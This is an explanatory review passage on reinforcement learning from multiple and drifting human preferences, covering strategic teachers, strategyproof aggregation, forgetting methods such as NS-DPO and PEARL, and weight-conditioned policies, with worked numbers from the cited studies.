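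Peschl and colleagues tested MORAL in a small grid world with six lost people and a fire extinguisher. The scripted teacher ranked behavior first by how many people the agent saved, then by how long it spent at the extinguisher. After 25 comparisons, MORAL saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40 of the 75 steps at the extinguisher. The 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues saved 5.62 people after 1,000 comparisons, but spent only 12 steps there. But MORAL also had help from 50 demonstrations of saving people and a programmed reward for using the extinguisher.

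In a larger delivery task, the demonstrations came from one agent that helped people and another that cleaned tiles. Peschl and colleagues varied the desired balance between delivering, helping and cleaning. With 25 comparisons, MORAL usually came close to the desired balance, but it came much less close when 10% of the answers were random.

MORAL can trade off several experts' rewards, but a single expert decides the balance by answering questions. Its fixed rewards may also be a weakness. In Adikari and colleagues' tests on MO-Hopper, MORAL's returns peaked partway through training and then declined, which they attribute to the agent reaching situations that the demonstrations did not cover.

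Fixed rewards can also give some protection against a teacher who prefers harmful behaviour. Both demonstrators in the delivery task avoided breaking vases. Peschl and colleagues then used a scripted teacher that always preferred the run with more broken vases, but the agent still broke fewer as training continued. This happened because the teacher could change only how much each demonstrator's reward counted, and both rewards discouraged breaking vases. The protection disappears if even one of the learned rewards encourages the harmful behaviour.

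### Why a teacher may exaggerate

So far, each teacher has answered honestly. But under averaging, B gets only 3.8 and could do better by answering as if only gentleness mattered. The table shows what happens if B does this, and if A then responds by claiming to care only about speed.

| Reports | Average for Fast | Average for Gentle | Average for Middle | A's true utility | B's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
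| Both honest | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 9.2 | 3.8 |
| B exaggerates | 5.6 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 7.8 |
| Both exaggerate | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 9.2 | 3.8 |

B's exaggeration doubles B's utility and halves A's. When A also exaggerates, the robot goes back to Fast, but the learner is now wrong about both teachers' preferences and may make poor choices on other tasks.

The learner would struggle to detect this exaggeration from comparisons. B's honest and exaggerated utilities rank the three policies in the same order, so only the rate of mistakes differs. With β = 1, B would pick Fast over Gentle about once in 56 answers if honest and about once in 1,100 if exaggerating. B can therefore exaggerate just by answering more consistently.

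*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a teacher can also gain by lying about something they don't care about. In its example, the first teacher cares only about the first feature and the second teacher only about the second. Option a scores 0.5 on both features, while option b scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. If both teachers are honest, a has the higher total, 1.0 compared with 0.75.

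If the first teacher pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, the total for a drops to 0.5 and the learner picks b. The first teacher's true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second's falls from 0.5 to 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one strategic teacher can make the policy from such a method almost worthless.

They prove that maximin methods can be manipulated too. If the robot used the scores teachers stated, B could claim to be 3 points worse off whatever the robot did. Maximin would then pick Gentle, as the shifted utilities above show.

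Multi-principal assistance games model this problem more generally. In an assistance game, an agent acts for a person whose goals it has to infer, and in Fickinger and colleagues' 2020 version, one agent acts for several people. Each person then has to consider how their feedback will affect the agent's choice between them. To exaggerate through demonstrations, B would have to do the chores in a way that B doesn't like, whereas B loses nothing by giving a misleading answer to a comparison.

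### Rules that reward honesty

A rule is strategyproof if no teacher can expect to do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. The simplest example is a random dictatorship, in which the learner picks one teacher by lottery and follows that teacher's report. A teacher's report matters only if that teacher is picked, and then the teacher does best by being honest.

If the robot chooses between Fast and Gentle with equal chances, A gets 6.7 on average and B gets 5.8. Their mean utility is 6.25, slightly below the 6.5 that averaging achieves with honest reports. The chances have to be fixed in advance. The 40–60 split that gives both teachers 6.2 depends on their utilities, so calculating it from their reports would give them a reason to exaggerate again.

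Strategyproof rules can lose much more utility in other situations. Suppose ten teachers each have a personal favourite that is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and a compromise is worth 0.99 to everyone. Whichever teacher wins the lottery picks their favourite, so average utility is 0.1 instead of the 0.99 that the compromise would give.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that no strategyproof method can avoid this kind of loss in general. With k teachers, such a method can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average utility, even with unlimited data. Their proof uses a classic result from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one teacher or choose between two options fixed in advance. Those two options might be nearly worthless to everyone.

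To do better, they also assume the agent can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently of the others. Their method estimates each teacher's weight on each feature and takes the median. For three teachers with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, both the median and the average are 0.5. If the third teacher claims a weight of 100, the average jumps to 33.6 but the median stays at 0.5. When features are independent, the agent only needs to know whether more of each one is better, so the median works like a majority vote and teachers gain nothing by exaggerating.

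Because the learner estimates the weights from limited answers, the method considers every median that is plausible given the data, then chooses the policy with the best worst case. This makes it approximately strategyproof, and the possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of answers per teacher. The data must also cover all the policies that a lie could lead to, not just the best one.

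The household robot doesn't meet the independence assumption, because it can't have Fast's speed and Gentle's gentleness at the same time. Even where the assumption holds, one term in the bound on the method's loss is proportional to k/√n, so doubling the number of teachers requires four times as many answers from each to keep that term the same. The median can also differ from the average when a few teachers have strong preferences. If nine teachers give a feature a weight of −0.1 and one gives it +2, the average is positive but the median is negative.

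Wojtowicz and colleagues examine the same problem with preferences. Suppose nine teachers prefer x to y by 0.1, and the tenth prefers y by 10. A random dictatorship picks x 90% of the time, which produces less total utility than tossing a coin. Averaging honest reports would pick y, but that relies on the tenth teacher's claim about how strongly they prefer it. Teachers have a reason to exaggerate if the rule takes strength of preference into account, but ignoring it can badly hurt those who care most.

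They measured this loss on human preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In all four datasets, a random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare, because small groups with strong preferences against a nearly indifferent majority were uncommon. Some people still did worse than they would have under random choices. In the chatbot data, from 2,387 annotators, averaging and pooling also left some people worse off in this way. A floor prevented this but lowered average welfare, and a small number of people accounted for most of that reduction.

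Their analysis also supports pooling in some cases. A pooled model is strategyproof if annotators always choose the option they prefer and the system encounters the same mix of questions in use as in training. This result applies to a system that chooses between options at random, with probabilities that reflect the annotators' votes, but not to an agent that searches for the behaviour with the highest pooled reward, because a tiny lead can then determine everything it does.

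Payments can also encourage honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to methods that use payments to elicit honest opinions even when nobody can check the answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many applications. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) updates each worker's weight after every round to give honest workers more long-term influence or payment. But when people have different values, disagreement with the other workers is not evidence of dishonesty.

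Repeated rounds also let teachers see how the robot responds and change their answers. If B begins to exaggerate after a week of Fast, B's answers will seem to show a shift towards gentleness, even though B's preferences haven't changed.

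## How can a learner keep up with preferences that drift?

Suppose B answers honestly and B's weight on speed really is rising, by 0.01 a week. Every past answer is slightly out of date, the oldest ones most of all. The learner can't average out B's mistakes using only the latest few answers, but if it uses the whole record, it will estimate what B wanted months ago.

### How much history to use

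Let L be the number of recent answers that the learner uses. Averaging over L answers reduces the random error in proportion to 1/√L. If B's weight moves by ρ between answers, the oldest answer in the set is out of date by about ρL. The total error is therefore at most about

error = c/√L + ρL,

where c is the typical error of an estimate based on one answer. The best L is where the slope of this curve is zero:

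−c/(2L^(3/2)) + ρ = 0, so L = (c/2ρ)^(2/3).

With this L, the error is about 1.9 × c^(2/3) × ρ^(1/3), of which two thirds comes from noise and one third from staleness.

For example, suppose B answers ten questions a week, so that ρ is 0.001, and c is 0.5.

| Answers used | Noise | Staleness | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (one week) | 0.158 | 0.010 | 0.168 |
| 40 (four weeks) | 0.079 | 0.040 | 0.119 |
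| 100 (ten weeks) | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.150 |
| 260 (half a year) | 0.031 | 0.260 | 0.291 |

The learner does best with a history of about 40 answers. To halve the remaining error, it would have to ask eight times as often, because the error depends on the cube root of ρ. If preferences were fixed, four times as many answers would be enough, collected at any pace.

In *BECON*, Bui and Huynh (2026) derive a bound of this form for an agent that infers hidden weights from its recent experience. In their model, the weights move a fraction ρ of the way towards a new random target at each step. Two sets of weights can't be more than √2 apart, so no step is longer than √2 × ρ, and the average staleness over the history is at most √2 × ρ(L + 1)/2. They assume the 1/√L term rather than prove it. The bound covers the worst case, in which every step leads further away from the old weights. Random targets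 often bring the weights back, so old experience should be less misleading than the bound implies.

They tested different history lengths on simulated robots. The weights changed every 50 steps, and the agent saw a noisy reading of the current weights. The table shows the average reward per step, calculated with the true weights at that step.

| Steps of history | Cheetah, two objectives | Ant, four objectives | Cheetah, five objectives |
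|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.40 | 7.33 | 5.36 |
| 2 | 4.40 | 8.34 | 6.50 |
| 4 | 4.54 | 8.60 | 6.98 |
| 8 | 4.41 | 7.98 | 4.16 |
| 16 | 4.40 | 7.94 | 5.92 |

A four-step history worked best on all three tasks, which fits the trade-off. But on the last task 16 steps did better than eight, which staleness can't explain, and the results for this test don't include variation between runs. Even a 16-step history would have included a change of weights only about a third of the time.

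The formula also predicts that if preferences drift eight times as fast, the best history length falls to a quarter of what it was. Bui and Huynh varied the drift rate eightfold, from 0.05 to 0.40, but they didn't search for the best history length at each rate.

### Sliding windows and discounts

The simplest way to limit staleness is a sliding window, which gives the last L answers full weight and drops the rest. Discounting instead gradually reduces each answer's weight as newer ones arrive. An answer that is k answers old gets weight λ^k, where the forgetting factor λ is slightly below 1.

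With pooling, the teacher who switched to y after answering x 60 times would have to answer y 61 times before the model favoured y. With λ = 0.95, 14 new answers outweigh all the old ones, however many there are, because the latest n answers carry about 1 − 0.95^n of the total weight, which first exceeds half at n = 14.

For a fair comparison, the window and the discounted average should be equally noisy. A discounted average is as noisy as a plain average of (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) answers, which is 39 when λ = 0.95. In a window of 39, new answers become the majority only after 20 have arrived, so discounting reacts sooner. However, discounting takes longer to forget old answers completely. After 39 new answers, the window contains no old ones, but they still have 14% of the weight in the discounted average.

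Son and colleagues build discounting into direct preference optimisation (DPO). Their method, NS-DPO, minimises

loss = −Σ λ^(T − t − 1) × ln(1/(1 + exp(−h))),

h = τ × [ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) − ln(π(b)/π₀(b))].

The sum runs over all comparisons. In each one, the teacher chose response a over response b at time t, and T is the present. π(a) is the probability that the model in training gives to response a, and π₀(a) is the probability that the original model gives it. So h measures how far training has moved the model towards the chosen response, and τ sets the scale. With λ = 1, this is ordinary DPO.

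### What NS-DPO achieves

Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on Llama-2-7b, using preference data altered so that the labels changed over 100 time steps. In one test, the labels came from one reward model up to a certain step and from another afterwards. When the change came at step 81, only a fifth of the labels were current, but a forgetting factor of 0.95 per step raised their share of the total weight to about 65%. NS-DPO predicted more than half of the new preferences correctly in every version of this test. Across the tests with a sudden change, it led the methods that ignore time by up to 20 percentage points, and its lead was largest when the change came late and affected most of the labels.

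The NS-DPO experiments also simulated gradual drift by blending survey opinions from the United States into those from Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted the final opinions with over 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for DPO. Adding the time step to the prompt made little difference, perhaps because the model has to extrapolate to a date outside its training data.

NS-DPO matched DPO on data without drift. Discounting older comparisons did not hurt its performance because it had 10,000 comparisons, which at λ = 0.95 contain about as much information as 3,900 equally weighted ones. A robot with only a few hundred answers would lose more from the same discount.

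Choosing λ is harder in practice than in these tests. For a third dataset, whose labels switched from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, Son and colleagues calculated λ from the time of the switch. Their formula gives 0.91 for a switch at step 50 and 0.77 for one at step 80. A learner that doesn't know when the switch happened couldn't set λ this way.

Their theory also requires advance knowledge, in this case of the variation budget V, an upper limit on the total distance the true parameters move, summed over time steps. With d parameters and λ = 1 − √(V/(dT)), they prove that the policy's shortfall in expected reward is at most on the order of d × √V × n^(−1/4), apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of comparisons. The proof covers policies whose scores are linear in known features, and it requires data from every time step.

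Under this bound, halving the shortfall takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times under the usual bounds for fixed preferences. If preferences drift at a steady rate, V grows in proportion to n and the bound gets worse with more data. The bound is therefore most useful when preferences change for a while and then settle.

In an experiment with artificial data, preferences followed that pattern, staying fixed, rotating and then staying fixed again. The formula gives a λ of about 0.94 here, but values from 0.5 to 0.9 reached similar accuracy, although lower ones needed more training. A sliding window that exactly covered the final fixed period eventually did as well, but it also took longer to train.

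### Detecting a change and starting again

With a window or a discount, a learner forgets old answers at the same rate whether or not the teacher's preferences have changed. It could instead keep all the teacher's answers until it detects a change, then discard them. One standard method keeps a running score that rises by 1 when an answer contradicts the teacher's old preference and falls by 1 when an answer agrees with it, but never drops below zero. When the score reaches a threshold, the learner discards the stored answers and starts again.

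The table shows how long this takes on average, for a teacher who either keeps the old preference or fully reverses it.

| How often the teacher is right | Threshold | Answers until a false alarm | Answers until a real reversal sets it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 110 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 3 | 1,020 | 3.6 |
| 60% | 3 | 21 | 8.0 |
| 60% | 11 | 1,230 | 45 |

The learner can detect a change in a careful teacher's preferences within four answers while avoiding nearly all false alarms, but it needs 45 answers to detect a change in a careless teacher's preferences with a similarly low false-alarm rate. If it used a single threshold for all teachers, false alarms would keep resetting what it knows about the careless ones.

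A false alarm makes the learner discard answers that are still valid. With c = 0.5 again and fixed preferences, 100 answers reduce the error to 0.05. After a reset and five new answers, the error is 0.22, and the learner has to ask another 95 questions to bring it back to 0.05. This method also handles gradual drift poorly, because there is no single moment of change to detect. B's answers about Fast and Gentle would become less consistent for months before they reversed.

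### Keeping a running belief

A learner can also avoid an all-or-nothing reset by keeping a probability for each preference that B might have. Before each answer, it adjusts these probabilities for the chance that B has changed. If it believes with probability p that B prefers Gentle, and the chance of a change between answers is 1%, then p becomes 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p). When the answer arrives, the learner updates this probability with Bayes' rule.

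If B is right 90% of the time, p never rises above about 99.9%, no matter how often B chooses Gentle. From that level, two votes for Fast in a row bring p down to about 50%.

A learner that tracks weights instead of a single choice can adjust its estimate a little after each answer. *PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) does this for summaries of product reviews. The system keeps a weight for each theme, such as durability or value for money, and picks review sentences that match the weights. It then compares the user's rating of the summary with a baseline from that user's past ratings. A rating above the baseline increases the weights on the themes the summary emphasised.

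The usual form of such an update multiplies each weight by exp(s × f × z) and then rescales the weights to add up to 1, where f is the rating minus the baseline, z is the theme's share of the summary and s is the step size. With s = 1, a summary that is 90% about speed and is rated 0.3 above the baseline raises a speed weight of 0.2 to 0.24. Roy and colleagues keep every estimated weight above a small minimum, which also helps with drift because multiplication can't raise a weight from zero. Yu and colleagues found that people who rated a robot grew more generous over time, and Roy and colleagues' baseline should also offset some of that change.

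Their adaptation tests used simulated feedback. In a separate study with people, participants preferred summaries written for a particular scenario to generic ones in 69.9% of comparisons. This result supports personalisation, but the study didn't test whether the system can follow a person whose interests change.

BECON combines a belief with what the user currently says. A recurrent network reads the recent history and produces estimated weights and an uncertainty u for each. The agent then acts on

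(1 − α) × stated weight + α × estimated weight, with α = α_max × exp(−u).

Suppose the stated weight on speed is 0.2, the estimate is 0.6 and α_max is 0.5. With u = 0.5, α is 0.30 and the agent acts on a weight of 0.32. With u = 2, α is 0.07 and the agent acts on a weight of 0.23, which is close to the stated one. Bui and Huynh show that the ideal α also depends on how noisy the stated weight is. Their formula accounts for this noise only through α_max, which is fixed.

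The choice of α_max had a large effect on the five-objective cheetah task, where the agent scored 5.31 with α_max = 0, 6.94 with 0.25 and 1.66 with 1.0. On the four-objective ant task, the agent scored between 8.42 and 8.50 at every setting, so the correction made almost no difference.

BECON did better than three other methods on all eight tasks with changing weights. Its lead ranged from 0.05 on a building-control task (7.08 against 7.03) to 1.08 on a humanoid robot task (4.45 against 3.37). But it also had the best results when the weights were fixed, so better tracking of changing weights may explain only part of its lead.

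In this set-up, the hidden weights also don't affect the environment or the objective scores that the agent observes. The only evidence about them in the history is the earlier noisy readings, so the belief can do little more than smooth those readings. The agent doesn't infer preferences from a teacher's judgements. For related work on recovering hidden preferences when priorities change, Bui and Huynh cite Dynamic Preference Inference, proposed by Xianwei Cao and colleagues in *Learning What Matters Now* (2026). BECON adds a safety limit that can also drift, and the agent has to estimate it.

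### How far behind must a learner fall?

Dynamic regret measures how well a learner keeps up with changing preferences. It is the total, over all steps, of the difference between the reward of the best available choice under the preferences at that step and the reward of the learner's choice. Ordinary regret compares the learner with one fixed choice, which can be a poor standard once preferences have changed.

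The amount of unavoidable regret depends on the variation budget. When B's weights on speed and gentleness go from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.6 and 0.4, they move a distance of 0.57, whether the change happens overnight or over 40 weeks. If B instead uses one set of weights on weekdays and the other on weekends, the total distance is about 59 in a year.

If a learner stops updating, its regret grows linearly. Under B's new weights, Fast is worth 7.4 and Gentle 5.4, so a robot that always uses Gentle for B loses 2.0 on every task, or 200 after 100 tasks. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) prove a general version in *PEARL*. If a fraction f of users reverse their preferences and the system keeps choosing by its old model, its expected regret after m further interactions is at least f × m × Δ, where Δ is the average gap between the best option before the change and the best one after it. A language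 model trained once with NS-DPO faces the same problem as soon as training ends.

A learner that keeps updating can do better. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions*, study learners that choose an action, see a noisy score for it and restart at regular intervals. Suppose the learner restarts every D steps. Ignoring constants, learning from scratch costs √D in each block, and with T/D blocks this adds up to T/√D. Drift within the blocks costs another D × V in total. The best block length is therefore proportional to (T/V)^(2/3), which gives a regret of

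T^(2/3) × V^(1/3).

Apart from logarithmic factors, no method can improve on these exponents in general. Dividing by T gives an average loss per step of (V/T)^(1/3), the cube root of the drift rate, as in the trade-off between noise and staleness. If V stays fixed while T grows eightfold, the average loss halves. If preferences drift at a constant rate, V/T doesn't shrink, and even the best learner loses a constant amount per step.

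Hu and colleagues prove their result for cases where the available actions change from step to step, as they do when an interactive learner chooses among new clips or responses each time. Earlier restarting and discounting methods had a weaker guarantee in such cases, T^(3/4) × V^(1/4). With T = 10,000 and V = 1, the earlier bound is 1,000 and the new one is 464, before constants. The new guarantee still requires the learner to know V, but another layer of learning can try different block lengths, with some overhead.

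These bounds assume numerical scores. In a duelling bandit, the learner picks two options and finds out only which one the teacher prefers. The same balance should apply there, because the error in estimates from comparisons also shrinks in proportion to 1/√L, but Hu and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case. The constants would probably be larger, since each comparison carries little information.

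### When only some teachers change

So far, one forgetting rate has applied to everything the learner knows. That works badly if A's preferences stay the same while B's drift, because no shared window suits both. With the figures from the first example, a window of 40 answers per teacher is best for B but leaves A's estimate with an error of 0.079. A window of 400 would reduce A's error to 0.025 but raise B's to 0.425.

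Keeping a separate history for each teacher would solve this if there were only two and they answered often. With thousands of teachers who each answer a few times, the learner has to use one model for all of them, and forgetting in that model affects every teacher. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy designed PEARL for this case. It repeatedly chooses one of several options for a user, receives the user's rating and updates a shared neural network that predicts ratings.

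The network represents each pairing of user and option with 128 features. PEARL records how much evidence it has in each direction of this feature space, and treats a prediction as uncertain if it relies on directions with little evidence. In standard methods of this kind, uncertainty only falls. It falls from 1 to 0.1 after 99 ratings in the same direction, and keeps falling even if later ratings contradict the predictions.

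PEARL changes this as follows:

1. It chooses the option with the highest total of predicted rating plus 4 × the user's average error × the uncertainty.
2. After seeing the rating, it lowers the uncertainty in that direction as usual.
3. If the prediction error is larger than the user's average error, it adds 0.01 × error² back to the squared uncertainty, in that direction only.
4. It updates the user's average error to 0.3 × the old average + 0.7 × the latest error.

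Suppose the model's average error for a user is 0.1, then the user changes their mind and the next prediction is wrong by 0.8. The uncertainty rises from 0.10 to 0.13, the average error rises to 0.59, and the bonus for trying a similar option again rises from 0.04 to 0.30. Uncertainty stays low for users with different features, and users with a low average error still get the options the model predicts they will like.

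PEARL's selective forgetting applies only to its confidence. Its predictions change when the network retrains on the 2,000 most recent ratings, which the simpler online learners in the tests also do. PEARL's contribution is to decide where to look for new evidence. A learner that always picks the option it currently rates highest can miss alternatives that have become better. In a simulation where all ten users reversed their preferences, such a learner scored 0.711, compared with 0.776 for random choices and 0.848 for PEARL.

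### PEARL's results

The main test used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models. After initial training, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy reversed some users' ratings all at once, so that each of these users' favourite response became their lowest rated. The table shows average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, after ten passes through the data. The highest possible average was 0.875.

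| Users who changed | PEARL | PEARL without step 3 | Always picks the favourite | No updates | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.681 | – | 0.684 | 0.664 | 0.554 |
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.649 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.616 | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.640 | 0.621 | 0.480 | 0.537 |

Selective forgetting added about 2.5 points when at least half of the users changed and almost nothing when a quarter did. In another test, preferences changed quickly over three passes and then settled. PEARL beat the learner that always picks the favourite by 3.6 points in that test, close to its 4.0-point lead when half of the users changed abruptly.

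The ten passes repeated the same interactions, which a real system can't do. After a single pass, PEARL led by 0.4 points when half of the users had changed, which was not statistically significant, and by 4.7 points when three quarters had changed.

PEARL also helped most with users whom the model had predicted well before the change. The gain was negligible for users it had predicted badly, much as a change is harder to detect in a careless teacher. When half of the users had changed, removing all user features lowered PEARL's score from 0.641 to 0.612.

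Methods that forget uniformly mostly did worse. Sliding windows of 200 to 1,000 interactions scored between 0.544 and 0.560, barely better than random. These windows were probably far too short, since with 1,500 users even the longest held less than one interaction per user on average. A forgetting factor of 0.99 scored about 6 points below PEARL, while 0.999 did about as well as PEARL without step 3. Restarting, which also forgets uniformly, came within 2 points of PEARL.

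Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy calculate that if preferences change in s of d directions and uncertainty is spread evenly, uniform forgetting has to add d/s times as much total uncertainty as selective forgetting before the learner can update the directions that changed. With d = 128 and s = 5, that is about 26 times as much. However, the experiment reversed each affected user's whole ranking, so it tests whether the learner can cope when some users change, but not when a user changes only some preferences, such as how much they care about speed but not how much they care about gentleness.

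### Who pays for false alarms

When no user's preferences changed, PEARL scored 0.3 points less than the learner that always picks the favourite, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was clearer early in training. When preferences changed for a quarter of the users, PEARL was 1.3 points behind after one pass. It starts by treating every user as unpredictable, so it uses some of its first choices to explore even for users whose preferences it can already predict.

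Step 3 is not a strict test for change either, because an error only has to exceed the user's own average. Ordinary errors often do, and the step took effect in about 40% of interactions. A version that applied it after every rating scored 0.637 instead of 0.641, so the condition made little difference.

The average score also hides the difference in regret between users whose preferences changed and those whose preferences didn't. The table shows regret per interaction for each group when half of the users changed.

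| Method | Users who changed | Users who stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.227 | 0.240 |
| Always picks the favourite | 0.355 | 0.190 |

PEARL was much better for users who changed but 5 points worse for those who didn't. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy write elsewhere that the methods perform similarly for unchanged users and that PEARL leads by 5 points for changed users. Those results would give an overall lead of only 2.5 points, whereas the figures in the table average out to the overall scores of 0.641 and 0.601, a 4-point lead. By the table's figures, adapting to the users who changed made results worse for unchanged users, even with selective forgetting.

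## How can behaviour change without training from the start?

After a learner infers a teacher's new weights, the robot still needs a policy that suits them, and training one from scratch is slow. Adikari and colleagues trained for 750,000 steps on two of LEMUR's tasks, and a household robot would keep acting on preferences B no longer holds throughout that training.

How much training the robot can skip depends on what has changed. If B cares about the same objectives but weights them differently, the existing policies' scores stay valid and only the weighted sums change. With B's new weights of 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on gentleness, the sums are 7.4 for Fast, 6.0 for Middle and 5.4 for Gentle, so a robot that has kept all three policies can switch from Gentle to Fast on the next task.

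If B instead starts to care about noise, the robot has no noise scores to put into the sum, and it has never practised being quiet. A new objective is therefore much harder to handle than new weights.

### Choosing from a stored set

The simplest approach is to store several policies and each one's average score on every objective. When the weights change, the learner recalculates the weighted sums and picks the policy with the highest. If B's weight on speed is w, Fast is worth 2 + 9w and Gentle is worth 9 − 6w, so the robot should switch from Gentle to Fast when w rises above 7/15, or about 0.47.

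The robot can only choose from the policies it has stored. At the switching point, Fast and Gentle are both worth 6.2. A policy that scored 8 on speed and 7 on gentleness would be worth about 7.5, but the robot can't use that policy if it never trained it.

LEMUR's six policies differ in the weight they give each teacher rather than each objective, but such a set can still help when a teacher's preferences change. A policy that gives A a weight of 2/3 and the old B a weight of 1/3 puts a weight of 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.6 on speed, which matches B's new preference. A compromise between A and the old B would therefore suit the new B, provided that B's weight on speed stays between 0.2 and 0.8.

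The set is more useful for switching if its policies are evenly spread. Adikari and colleagues measured this with sparsity, which is based on the squared gaps between neighbouring policies' returns. Lower sparsity is better, although a set that collapses to a single policy also scores well. On MO-Hopper, LEMUR's sparsity was 250, compared with 1,068 for PbMORL. It was also lower on the other three tasks, but variation between runs could explain those differences.

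A robot in use can't see B's true utility, so it would have to choose a policy by predicted score or let B try several.

MO-Cheetah is also a weak test of switching. Adikari and colleagues tried a version of LEMUR that drew new random weights at every training update instead of giving each policy its own. The policies didn't take the weights as input, so all six were effectively learning one average behaviour. This version did about as well as the standard one, which suggests that the task hardly needs more than one policy.

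### One policy that takes the weights as input

The learner can train one network that takes the weights and the state as input, instead of storing many policies. When B's change alters the weights, the same network behaves differently at the next step.

*Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a network that predicts a separate return for each objective for every possible action. The agent multiplies each return by its objective's current weight and takes the action with the highest total.

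A network trained only on the current weights may forget how to behave under earlier ones, so the method uses every stored experience twice, once with the current weights and once with weights drawn at random from the earlier ones. Suppose one step earned +1 for speed and −0.5 for gentleness. Its reward is −0.2 under B's old weights and +0.4 under the new ones, so the network learns from the same step to avoid the action under the old weights and take it under the new ones. The method also keeps a varied set of experiences in its replay buffer, which speeds up learning across a wide range of weights, according to *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023).

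In *Robust Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Preferences*, Buet-Golfouse and Pahwa (2023) treat the weights as part of the state and model how they change. In principle, an agent that does this could prepare for a change it expects. If B usually wants speed in the evening, the robot could do the fragile dishes in the afternoon.

Li (2024), in *Multi-expert Preference Alignment in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a version called GPB PPO for small grid worlds. It builds on PPO, a common training algorithm that learns from recent runs and then discards them, so it can't reuse old experience under new weights. GPB PPO instead covers the range of weights by sampling:

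1. It runs several copies of the environment in parallel and gives each copy its own random weights.
2. It adds the weights to the agent's view of the grid. For weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it adds one layer with 0.7 in every square and another with 0.3.
3. After every four episodes, it draws new weights for all the copies.

Li tested the policy with weights that were fixed, changed over time or depended on the agent's position in the grid. According to Li, the policy can generalise to any given preference without retraining. But the agent always receives the new weights, so it never has to detect a change. It also follows only one set of weights at a time, so it is "multi-expert" in the sense that it can serve different experts in turn, but it does not resolve disagreements between them.

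Discarding experience may also slow training. When Adikari and colleagues replaced LEMUR's training algorithm with PPO, it learned far less in the same number of steps. They tested this on a simulated running robot, so the slowdown could be smaller in a grid world.

### A robot that adjusts how it passes people

The best evidence from physical robots for weight-conditioned policies comes from navigation. In *Learning Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation with Demonstrations*, De Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz (2024) trained a wheeled robot to drive past a person and several obstacles to reach a goal. Three adjustable weights, which add up to 1, set how much priority the robot gives to keeping its distance from the person, saving time and imitating a demonstrated route.

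A fourth part of the reward covers progress towards the goal and collisions, and its weight is always 1. A collision subtracts 1,000 points. With full weight on saving time, each decision subtracts 10 points. A typical run lasts 17.3 seconds at five decisions per second, so its total time penalty is about 865 points, less than the penalty for one collision. The fixed weight and large collision penalty keep the user from accidentally giving up basic safety.

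A script, rather than a person, produced the demonstrated route. The robot drove to within a metre of the human, circled around them, then headed for the goal. The researchers trained a policy to imitate this route, added increasing amounts of random noise to the policy's actions, and fitted a reward model that preferred the less noisy runs. They chose a route that conflicted with the other two objectives so its influence would be easy to see.

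After 600,000 steps in simulation, the policy was tested in 100 random scenes for each set of weights. The table also shows a version that received only laser distance readings, without the person's position.

| Measure | Full version | Without the person's position |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate across all weights | 100% | 96.8% |
| Closest approach to the person, with full weight on distance | 1.18 m | 0.52 m |
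| Deviation from the demonstrated route, with full weight on imitation | 0.41 m | 0.57 m |
| Travel time, with full weight on saving time | 17.3 s | 16.9 s |

An agent trained only to reach the goal and avoid collisions came within 0.64 m of the person and succeeded 97% of the time. The weight-conditioned policy was therefore at least as reliable as a single-purpose policy. It gave the person more room by driving closer to the obstacles. It couldn't do this without the person's position, because the laser readings were too coarse to distinguish a person from a box. A weight on an objective is therefore of little use if the robot can't observe what the objective depends on.

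The same policy then ran on two real robots, a Turtlebot like the simulated one and a Toyota robot that it had never trained on. Both changed their routes when the weights changed. The Turtlebot weaved from side to side when all the weight was on distance, and the Toyota robot followed the demonstrated route less closely. The researchers supplied the positions of the person and the goal. They present the routes as evidence and don't report success rates.

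These tests show that the policy responds to its weights, but not that people like the result. Every test set at least one of the three adjustable weights to zero, so none required balancing all three. The weights also stayed fixed during each run. The policy should be able to handle a change midway through a run because it receives the weights at every step, but a change when the robot is already close to the person would be a harder test.

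### Successor features

A stored set makes the robot pick one policy for the whole task. Successor features let it combine parts of several policies. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a reward that is a weighted sum of features φ, which play the same role as objective scores. For each stored policy i, the agent learns

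ψᵢ(s, a) = the expected value of φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …

where φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the feature vectors at successive steps. In words, ψᵢ is the discounted total of each feature if the agent takes action a in state s and follows policy i from then on. These totals don't depend on anybody's weights. When the weights w change, the agent gets the new value of every stored policy from a single multiplication:

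Qᵢ(s, a) = w · ψᵢ(s, a).

It then applies generalised policy improvement. In each state, it looks at every action followed by every stored policy, and takes the action with the highest value:

π(s) = the action a that maximises maxᵢ w · ψᵢ(s, a).

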